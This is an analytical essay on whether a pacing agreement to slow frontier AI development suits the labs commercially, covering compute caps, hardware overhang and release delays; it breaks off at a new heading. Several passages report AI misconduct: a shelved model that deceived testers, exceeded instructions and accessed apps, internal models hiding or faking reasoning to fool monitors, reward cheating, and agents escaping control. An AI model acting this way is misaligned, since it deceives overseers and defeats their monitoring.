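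The harness also affects how much turnover hurts. If a product works only with one model, customers find it hard to leave, but its maker may have to rebuild it when a better model arrives. A product that works with any model can switch to the better one, though the lab that supplied the old model may then lose the business. The labs would therefore gain most from slower turnover in products that depend on a close fit with their own models and are expensive to adapt. Coding agents depend on a close fit, but Claude Code's rapid improvement suggests that they may not be very expensive to adapt.

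### Why a lab can't get this by slowing down alone

The insurance assistant earns money until any lab, including a rival, releases a better model. If one lab lengthens its release cycle to six months while a competitor keeps launching every three, the assistant still lasts three months and still loses 10. The lab also has an older model than its competitor. An agreement between two labs has the same result if a third stays out and its models are good enough to take the customers.

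In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to cooperate than for both to refuse.

This helps to answer an objection to Thompson. OpenAI's executives were openly discussing the capability gap in January and February 2026, yet the labs kept racing for months. If unused capability were a good reason to slow down, one might expect them to have slowed. But their conduct doesn't refute a shared interest in slowing, because each lab could have wanted everyone to slow down and still have had to keep up while the others raced.

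The order of events counts against unused capability as the reason the calls for pacing came when they did. In January, Osborne (2026) warned on OpenAI's behalf in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that a few countries would pull ahead if the gap between what AI can do and how it is used kept growing. But OpenAI appealed for a slower race only after AI had begun to speed up AI research and the company's own models had broken into Hugging Face. Unused capability may also have grown sharply between January and the appeal, but the January figures can't show whether it did.

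Even if all its rivals slowed down, a lab might not keep the gain from a slowdown, because a pacing agreement leaves labs free to undercut one another on price. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, ten days after Amodei's essay. In October, *Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that the software company Rippling had moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, which was also offering discounts to Replit, DataCamp and a US bank. Labs that could no longer win customers with a much better model might cut their prices further. Customers would then get most of the benefit of the slowdown, unless the labs also agreed on prices, which would be price-fixing.

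### What the labs would give up

New models also earn money, and a slower race would mean fewer of them. Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst, argued in June 2026, when the US government was restricting access to frontier models, that a lab has only a short time to profit from a model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Once the model is no longer at the frontier, competition appears and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens that time.

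Ball was objecting to delays that used up part of the window in which a lab can sell a model before newer ones replace it. A pacing agreement could lengthen that window by delaying the newer models. But the lab would also release fewer models, and whether it gained overall would depend on how much a new model earns compared with the products the lab could build on an old one.

In the invented example, let *L* be the profit from each new model by itself, after the cost of training it. As before, the next model makes the assistant worthless, so the lab builds an assistant only if models last long enough.

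| Over one year | A new model every three months | A new model every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the models themselves | 4*L* | 2*L* |
| Profit from assistants | 0, because the lab builds none | 40, from two assistants |
| Total | 4*L* | 2*L* + 40 |

The slower schedule is better for the lab only if *L* is below 20, the profit on one assistant. Above that, the lab does better by racing, however much capability it leaves unused. The threshold would be higher for a real lab that could build many products on each model, and lower for one that could adapt its old products cheaply.

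The public evidence on *L* is mixed. Some customers chose alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model, which suggests that a stronger model doesn't always bring in more money. But if Evans is right about OpenAI's advertising plans, the company thought it was worth giving free users its strongest models because those models would make them use ChatGPT more.

Training costs also matter here because they reduce *L*, and they are central to another commercial interpretation of the pacing campaign. Four days after Amodei's essay, Semafor's technology editor argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a multibillion-dollar race to build the biggest and most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch" (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that expects to spend less on the race can promise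 investors profits sooner.

As his title shows, Albergotti goes further than Thompson, who thinks the labs' concern about safety is real and the commercial benefit is a convenient addition. High training costs give a lab an interest in slowing down, but that interest may not be its motive. The pitch also wouldn't appeal to every investor, since anyone who bought shares expecting each new model to bring in more revenue would have reason to see a slower race as bad news.

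## What a slowdown would do with the computing power already bought

A lab that slows down might save money on future training, but it still has to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. A July presentation by OpenAI put its planned spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

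Spending such sums on computing power could make a lab either less or more willing to slow down. It might have to keep racing if only much better models could earn enough to cover the cost. Or it might have a reason to slow the race and sell more of what it already has.

### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments are better documented than OpenAI's because it has filed a prospectus. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which covers a wider set of signed contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable. Most of OpenAI's $730.4 billion in contracts have no disclosed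 cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of that total it could cancel.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capital behind such deals "bets on speed" and will not let the companies slow down. The chip bills alone don't imply this. Suppose a lab owes 100 this year for its chips. If it uses them to serve customers, it earns 130 this year. If it uses them for research, it earns nothing now but expects 180 next year from a better model. It pays the 100 in both cases, so the bill doesn't change which use is more profitable. The bill does affect whether the lab can afford to wait, because a lab with no money in the bank has to serve customers.

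Anthropic has enough cash to wait for a while. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the amount at $131 billion, nearly twice the payments due in the next year. But the company's revenue over nine months was only $33.24 billion, so it needs to grow to keep up with the later payments.

This need for growth is a better argument for the view of Rosenbacke and colleagues. In its July presentation, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which would be hard to reach with today's models. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also makes clear there that it will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own.

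Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is committed to paying for computing power, while its customers can leave at any time. A lab that slowed down alone would therefore still owe its bills and might lose the revenue that pays them. If its rivals slowed down too, customers would have less reason to leave. Fixed bills thus make slowing down alone riskier and a shared limit more attractive, provided the limit restricts research but not sales.

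Anthropic may also need less growth than its investors hope for. In December 2025 Amodei said that a lab that buys too little computing capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its scenarios, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short. If it has kept planning this way, it could still pay for its capacity if an agreement somewhat slowed its growth.

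### Moving chips from research to customers

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a plan that would limit AI research but not sales. The plan starts with companies disclosing how they use their computing power. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs audited figures on this use, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

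Under the procedure Larsen and Dean describe, each company would log every job on its chips, with the user, chip type and hours used. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since some chips are much faster than others, and sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around thirty randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the results.

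A cap on capability research would then move computing power to other uses. The full breakdown of their illustration is as follows (the shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding):

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research into more capable models | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
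| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some customer use of the models also feeds back into training. If that counts as capability work, its share falls from 66% to 20%.

The lab would have about 2.7 times as much computing power for customers as before, but probably not 2.7 times the revenue. It might have to cut prices to sell the extra capacity, and if the price per unit fell by 63%, its revenue would not rise at all. Prices could fall that far because every lab in the agreement would be shifting chips to serving customers at about the same time. Thompson wrote in March that demand was far above supply, and if that is still true, prices would fall less. Since the lab has to pay for most of the chips anyway, even a modest rise in revenue would help cover their cost.

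Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, by which they mean a very rapid rise in capability once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. That cap is tighter than the limit in their illustration, which stops at about 20%. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

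The cap might not delay progress by much more than a year, because it limits research to a share of the lab's computing power, and the permitted amount grows as the lab receives new chips. Lowering that share from 66% to 15% cuts research computing to less than a quarter of its original level. If the lab's total computing power triples every year, 15% of it will equal that original level after about sixteen months. If the total grows 2.2 times a year, this takes almost two years. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers would still make some progress under the cap.

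How far research slows depends on how much it needs computing power as well as labour. The evaluator METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have had a strong incentive to increase its research computing in step, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. He uses a model in which

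software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With the same amount of labour, a cut from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the rate of progress. The effect would be larger if much of the labour came from AI systems running on the capped chips.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a tenfold cut in a lab's computing power. It sets the growth rate of software efficiency equal to research effort divided by a difficulty term that rises as software improves. In the model, the lab never has to start again from scratch, for instance to train a new architecture. Doing so takes much longer with fewer chips, so a real cut would probably slow the lab somewhat more than the model predicts.

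A lab would have strong reasons to cheat. Larsen and Dean accept that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company could misclassify research or use chips outside the scope of the audit. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all the lab's computing power, a lab capped at 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

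Another proposal is to bar labs from using a new model for research until it is several months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research compute as about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay has more lasting effects. The delay leaves labs free to use all their chips, so it wouldn't create the same surplus of hardware.

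### How a surplus builds up under a limit

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball writes that he and most of the other signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. A temporary limit's effect on safety depends partly on what happens when it ends. The main objection is that the compute overhang would grow during the slowdown and progress would jump afterward.

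Take an invented lab whose computing power triples every year, under an agreement that lets the amount it uses for research grow only 1.5 times a year:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power available for research | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Computing power allowed for research | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | about 3.4 |
| Available ÷ allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

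After two years the lab has a fourfold compute overhang.

The surplus is smaller at measured growth rates. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's computing stock grows about 2.2 times a year. At that rate the lab would have 4.84 units after two years, just over twice its allowance of 2.25. Estrada's capacity figures for OpenAI imply growth closer to threefold a year. But the growth may not last, because Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

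Whether the overhang grows over time also depends on the type of cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard limit on the total computing power that companies put into research, as part of a layered set of restrictions. Under such a limit, the overhang grows for as long as the stock of chips grows faster than the allowance. If the cap is instead on the share of computing power that goes to research, the overhang appears at once and then stays the same size. A lab that cut its share from 66% to 15% would have a 4.4-fold overhang both on the first day and five years later, though the number of unused chips would be far larger by then.

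The surplus could become very large if a restriction lasted for many years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A, a longer-term proposal from the AI Futures Project and one of two that Larsen and Dean suggest as successors to their cap. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep adding hardware. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Research ideas would accumulate too, because companies could keep inventing methods they were not allowed to use.

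Forethought adds that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Someone who already thinks human extinction is 99% likely has little more to fear from a faster explosion. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the deal could create a new danger.

### Why the jump might be smaller

If labs can't use more chips for research, they may order fewer, and chip makers may then invest less in better ones. This argument is probably right about a long pause, but it is less convincing for a pacing agreement in the next few years, because the labs have already signed for so much computing power. OpenAI, for example, has an agreement for up to about 8 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 0.8 gigawatts should come online by 2028. An agreement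 that began in 2027 would be in force before any of those chips were running. Larsen and Dean's plan would also keep demand high by sending the chips to customers.

Even a large jump might not cancel the whole delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and finds that halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. In exponential terms, growth of 1.5 times a year is about half as fast as growth of 2.2 times. On this model, a lab would make one year of normal progress in two years under the limit, leaving it a year behind where it would have been.

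AI Impacts expects the lab to end up somewhere between quickly making up the whole year and resuming at its old speed and staying a year behind. A huge training run goes better if the lab has learned from a slightly smaller one the year before, and a lab under a cap will have missed some of those smaller runs. It may also have earned less money, attracted fewer researchers and had weaker AI tools to help with its work. It wouldn't necessarily lose revenue under Larsen and Dean's plan, which gives labs more to sell.

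Research also speeds up less than in proportion to computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a lab with about 3.5 times the computing power of a rival may do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, using all of the fourfold overhang in the example would roughly double the speed of research.

The parties could lift the limit gradually, but research computing would then have to grow faster than the stock until the overhang was gone. If the invented lab's stock keeps tripling each year and the parties want to remove the fourfold overhang over two years, research computing has to grow sixfold a year, compared with threefold if there had been no agreement. Over four years, it has to grow a little over fourfold a year. If the parties let the allowance grow only as fast as the stock, the overhang remains fourfold indefinitely.

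A gradual exit also requires the agreement to last until its planned end. AI Impacts says a ceiling could end suddenly if the policy expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a scare about a foreign rival. A lab might also secretly break the agreement. Voluntary limits look especially fragile because a company can abandon them without a vote by any legislature.

Historical examples of technologies catching up rapidly after a pause seem to be rare, which is some reassurance. In 2023 the researcher Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for other technologies in which an outside event had stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and progress had then caught up rapidly. He found only one case that came close, the land speed record. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, military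 and commercial aviation had developed the jet engine. Once builders put jet engines into cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

Other apparent examples had different causes. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators stalled because the existing designs had reached their limits, and recovered when engineers found better ones. Heninger also looked at the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He couldn't find good data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He said examples were lacking partly because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. He concluded that a hardware overhang was plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation after a pause.

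His search is good evidence that such jumps are rare, but the labs' situation differs from his cases. The builders of fast cars did not have jet engines on hand during the years without new speed records. A lab under a research cap would already have the chips running in its data centres, and could move many of them from serving customers to research without waiting for new equipment.

A slowdown could avoid the surplus by limiting hardware. Forethought leans towards banning the construction of new computing capacity and chip factories at first, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that proved a mistake, governments could allow more chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy existing data centres. The drawback is that capability gains from more hardware are probably safer than gains from new kinds of software, because developers can keep using models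 whose reasoning people can read.

A ban on new capacity would be much less attractive to the labs than Larsen and Dean's slowdown. It would reduce their future bills, since Anthropic's cloud payments depend on delivery, but it would also stop them from selling more services. Their commitments to buy computing power therefore give them a commercial reason to prefer a limit that leaves a hardware surplus.

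### Who would gain at the restart

When a slowdown ended, the labs with the most computing power could expand their research use the most, but their gain over other labs would depend on the type of cap. Suppose one lab has 9 units of computing power and another has 3. If an agreement allows each lab 2.25 units for research, they are equal while it lasts, but when it ends the larger lab can use three times as much as the smaller one. If the agreement caps research at 20% of each lab's computing power, they get 1.8 and 0.6 units, and the larger lab keeps its threefold advantage throughout. The larger lab should therefore prefer a percentage cap, and the smaller one a long-lasting common limit.

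AI Impacts warns that caps on training can use up a leading lab's head start, because followers catch up while the leader waits. The leader would regain its lead if, once the cap ends and it can use its chips fully again, it could quickly get to where it would have been without the cap. It would not regain the lead if its progress only resumed at its old speed.

By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the value of signed computing contracts, with Microsoft and Meta far behind. But that count leaves out the data centres that companies such as Google and Meta build for themselves, so it doesn't show who could put the most chips into research.

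Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and argues that it could therefore lose part of its research lead and still recover. This assumes that the ratio holds during the slowdown. Forethought expects China to come close to the American level of computing power under Plan A. It also expects more companies and countries to acquire enough computing power to run a dangerously fast intelligence explosion of their own, so a long restriction could increase the number of serious competitors.

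Having the largest stock of chips is also less useful to a lab that can't afford to take chips away from customers. Returning to the unpaced shares in Larsen and Dean's illustration would cost a lab much of the revenue it had come to rely on to pay its cloud bills. Google and Meta, which have large advertising businesses, could bear that loss more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

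## Time to make models safe enough to release, and for institutions to adapt

A lab can only sell models that it is willing and allowed to release, however many chips it has. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far stronger than their public ones, and were struggling to make the internal models safe enough to sell. A slower race could give them time to solve this problem. It could also lower the risk that an accident at one lab leads to stricter laws for all labs, and give customers and governments longer to prepare for what the models can do.

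### Models that fail their makers' own tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

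Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers would probably have paid for that persistence. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model's main improvement over GPT-6 Astra was handling tasks without human help. So the unauthorised behaviour may have been hard to remove without weakening the feature OpenAI hoped to sell.

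The decision seems to have set OpenAI back little. GPT-6 Astra had come out only that month, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A lab that can replace a failed model within two months does not have much need for an agreement to slow down.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies said the strongest internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely.

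Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It has driven much of the recent progress, but more capable models also get better at winning rewards by cheating. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models reportedly hide some of their reasoning or write a false version that satisfies a monitor. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. These insiders are anonymous, and it is unclear how many of their colleagues agree with them.

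Failed safety tests change how much a lab gives up by slowing down, as an invented example shows. A lab spends 30 units of money to train each model and earns 60 from each one that passes its safety tests. It can hurry and train four models a year, or it can do more safety work and train two, 90% of which pass on average.

profit in a year = number of models × (60 × share that pass − 30)

| Share of hurried models that pass | Profit from four hurried models | Profit from two careful models |
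|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 48 |
| 70% | 48 | 48 |
| 50% | 0 | 48 |

The lab does better by hurrying than by slowing down only if more than 70% of its hurried models pass. The example is too pessimistic in treating a failed model as a total loss, because the lab can still learn from the model and use it in research.

It also leaves out competitors. If a rival's models keep passing, a lab that trains only two a year may earn much less than 60 from each. The labs with the most failures therefore have the most to gain from a common slowdown, while a lab whose models pass has little reason to join. In August the two leading labs appeared to be in different positions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By November, according to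 Mills, both labs had models they were struggling to release.

Labs also set most of these tests themselves, so a lab that "cannot" release a model has often chosen not to, and could lower its standard if it needed the money. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A common standard would reduce that temptation and stop a rival from winning customers with a model that had the same faults.

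### What an accident at one lab costs the others

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

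In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies, possibly that month. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $1.1 billion, based on its projected 2026 revenue of about $36 billion. That is small compared with the $856 billion it plans to spend on computing and infrastructure by 2030. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost far more.

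New laws would also affect labs that had no accident. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the incident. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Sanders's effort to force a pause by law would go much further.

Suppose three labs are racing and each has a 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The lab responsible for an accident loses 100, and the other two lose 40 each because the laws passed in response bind everyone. Each lab then expects to lose 18 a year, 10 from its own accidents and 8 from the others'. A lab that removes its own risk by slowing down alone still expects to lose 8 a year. If all three slow down and remove their risks, none of them loses anything from accidents.

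The investigations are weaker evidence for this argument than they appear, because Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, so the scrutiny it faced wasn't due only to OpenAI's mistake. An accident can also help rivals if customers leave the lab responsible. California's complaint is about safeguards, which a lab could improve without slowing down. Legal risk gives labs a reason to favour pacing only if, as Amodei believes, safeguards can't keep up at the present speed.

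### Time to repair the weaknesses that AI finds

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Releasing such a model can expose a lab's own customers to attack before they have fixed the flaws.

Governments may also refuse to let a lab sell a model freely. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI itself planned a limited release for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning the model could find and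 exploit previously unknown flaws.

A staged release can give defenders a head start without any limit on training, but only until somebody else offers a model that can find the same security flaws. An agreement to slow down could lengthen the head start, but only for as long as developers outside the agreement, such as Chinese makers of open-weight models, remain behind.

How much a slowdown would help depends on how fast maintainers can fix the software flaws that new models find. If each model finds 1,000 flaws and maintainers can fix 100 a month, releasing a model every six months adds 400 flaws to the backlog with each release. Maintainers can keep up only if releases are at least ten months apart. If AI tools doubled the speed of repair, five months would be enough, so better tools for defenders could help as much as slower releases.

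### What the labs would do with a year or two

Amodei would use the extra time mainly for alignment research. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

He thinks the same amount of time would have been nearly useless in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those risks.

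It is reasonable to argue that a slowdown would give alignment researchers useful time. They can now examine a model that deceives its testers and try to fix it. But they would presumably learn even more from more capable models, so the argument works only if waiting for those models is too dangerous. In that case, extra time is most valuable while models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from but still weak enough to control.

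The argument is less convincing for institutions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If governments are that slow, they could have used extra time in 2023, even though alignment researchers had little to study then. He does include public deliberation among the benefits of pacing now.

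OpenAI's leaders give both reasons for slowing down. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. He didn't say in the quoted remarks how society would do this or how anyone would know when it had done so.

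Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the danger more concretely, as AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He also said OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that he wanted one. A company can write such a policy without waiting for its rivals to slow down. Extra time is more clearly necessary for work that is inherently slow, such as passing laws, training inspectors or replacing old software.

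### What restraint can buy

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to build new capabilities safely from the ability to measure the risk and the ability to hold back when necessary. He argues that holding back is useful mainly because it gives the other two time to improve.

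Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith would have AI systems do much of the research. An agreement would have to leave enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable models for this. He thinks some alternatives would take much longer. For example, enhancing human intelligence biologically, so that smarter people could solve the problem, would probably take more than a decade.

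Delay also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which might prevent many deaths and reduce other threats to civilisation. Carlsmith puts the average person's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile provided it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and to future generations.

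Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom, in an analysis that considers only people alive today, generally finds that slowdowns of at most a few years are worthwhile. On both views, the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Even a very high risk doesn't justify waiting another year if safety research has stalled. A lab would calculate differently because it bears the lost sales but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

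Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition of countries could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps somewhat longer, by controlling computing power. He is much more doubtful about a pause lasting decades, because algorithms keep improving and research on them is hard to police. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders stopped, an outsider with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might be slower during a pause, or faster if AI did more of the research. Amodei's year or two fits within these limits. A lab acting alone has much less time, because it falls behind once it has used up its lead.

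Carlsmith would also apply safety standards at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step, rather than have a single pause after which everyone races again. Within one country, a neutral regulator could approve each step, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft, and companies could keep their methods secret from one another. This would be much harder between the United States and China, because each would fear that the reviewers might pass its secrets to the other. He also worries that an international scheme could concentrate power in one project or country, or let authoritarian states catch up.

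### Holding back sales without slowing research

A lab can use its strongest model internally before it is able to sell it. Mills reports that people at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could keep using those models to speed up the development of their successors, and offer outsiders more limited products based on them. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

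The cost of failed safety tests is therefore a better reason to delay releases than to limit research. In the invented example above, the lab slows its training only because a failed model earns nothing. If failed models still speed up its research enough, the lab should keep training new ones and release one when it can.

Withholding a model from release doesn't prevent accidents. Fortune reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named and has since deactivated, played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Institutions also can't prepare for an unreleased model's abilities unless the lab discloses them, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

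OpenAI has restricted some internal work as well. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month it had still not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would slow research as well as sales if it bound every lab, but OpenAI's version is still a set of early guidelines.

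Even when research slows, labs may spend the extra time on things other than safety. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a cap frees 45% of a lab's computing power. Of this, 32 percentage points go to serving customers and only 7 to other research, including safety. That may still be a large increase for safety teams, but a simple cap doesn't require a lab to spend the time or the chips on safety.

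A limit tied to a safety milestone gives labs a stronger incentive to work on safety, because they can't build more capable models until they reach the milestone. Pachocki's proposed ceilings would work this way. But labs might then aim to pass the test rather than to make their models safe, much as models learn to cheat for rewards.

### Slowing down before the law requires it

Labs can also slow down voluntarily to avoid stricter rules. TechSpot points out that OpenAI announced a slowdown in August, just over a week after Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. The timing suggests the threat may have contributed, but it can't have been the only reason, because Altman had already said in July that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

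In a policy statement, OpenAI says it will work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Such standards could lead to a law or replace one. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, suspects they would replace one, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. His suspicion fits Altman and Brockman's November proposal, which gives government no role, better than it fits Amodei's, in which he asks for a federal law.

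A lab could favour a pacing agreement as a way to avoid a legally imposed pause, whatever its leaders believe about the danger. Sanders's pause would stop labs from training more capable models, whereas a pacing agreement would let them continue and help write the limits. But restraint by one or two labs may not delay such a law for long. If a lab outside the agreement caused the next serious accident, legislators would have little reason to exempt the others, so labs that want to avoid a pause need their rivals to be careful too.

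## Whether a pacing agreement would hold back rivals

A lab that needs its rivals to be careful may also want them to progress slowly, and critics soon suspected that this was part of the appeal of pacing. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports for NPR critics' view that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up.

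An agreement could protect the leading labs through safety rules that cost small firms more, through a shared limit that works like a cartel, or through export controls that keep chips from Chinese labs. But if a leading lab slows down while others don't, its lead shrinks, so whether an agreement protects the leaders depends largely on who has to follow it.

### Safety rules that cost small firms more

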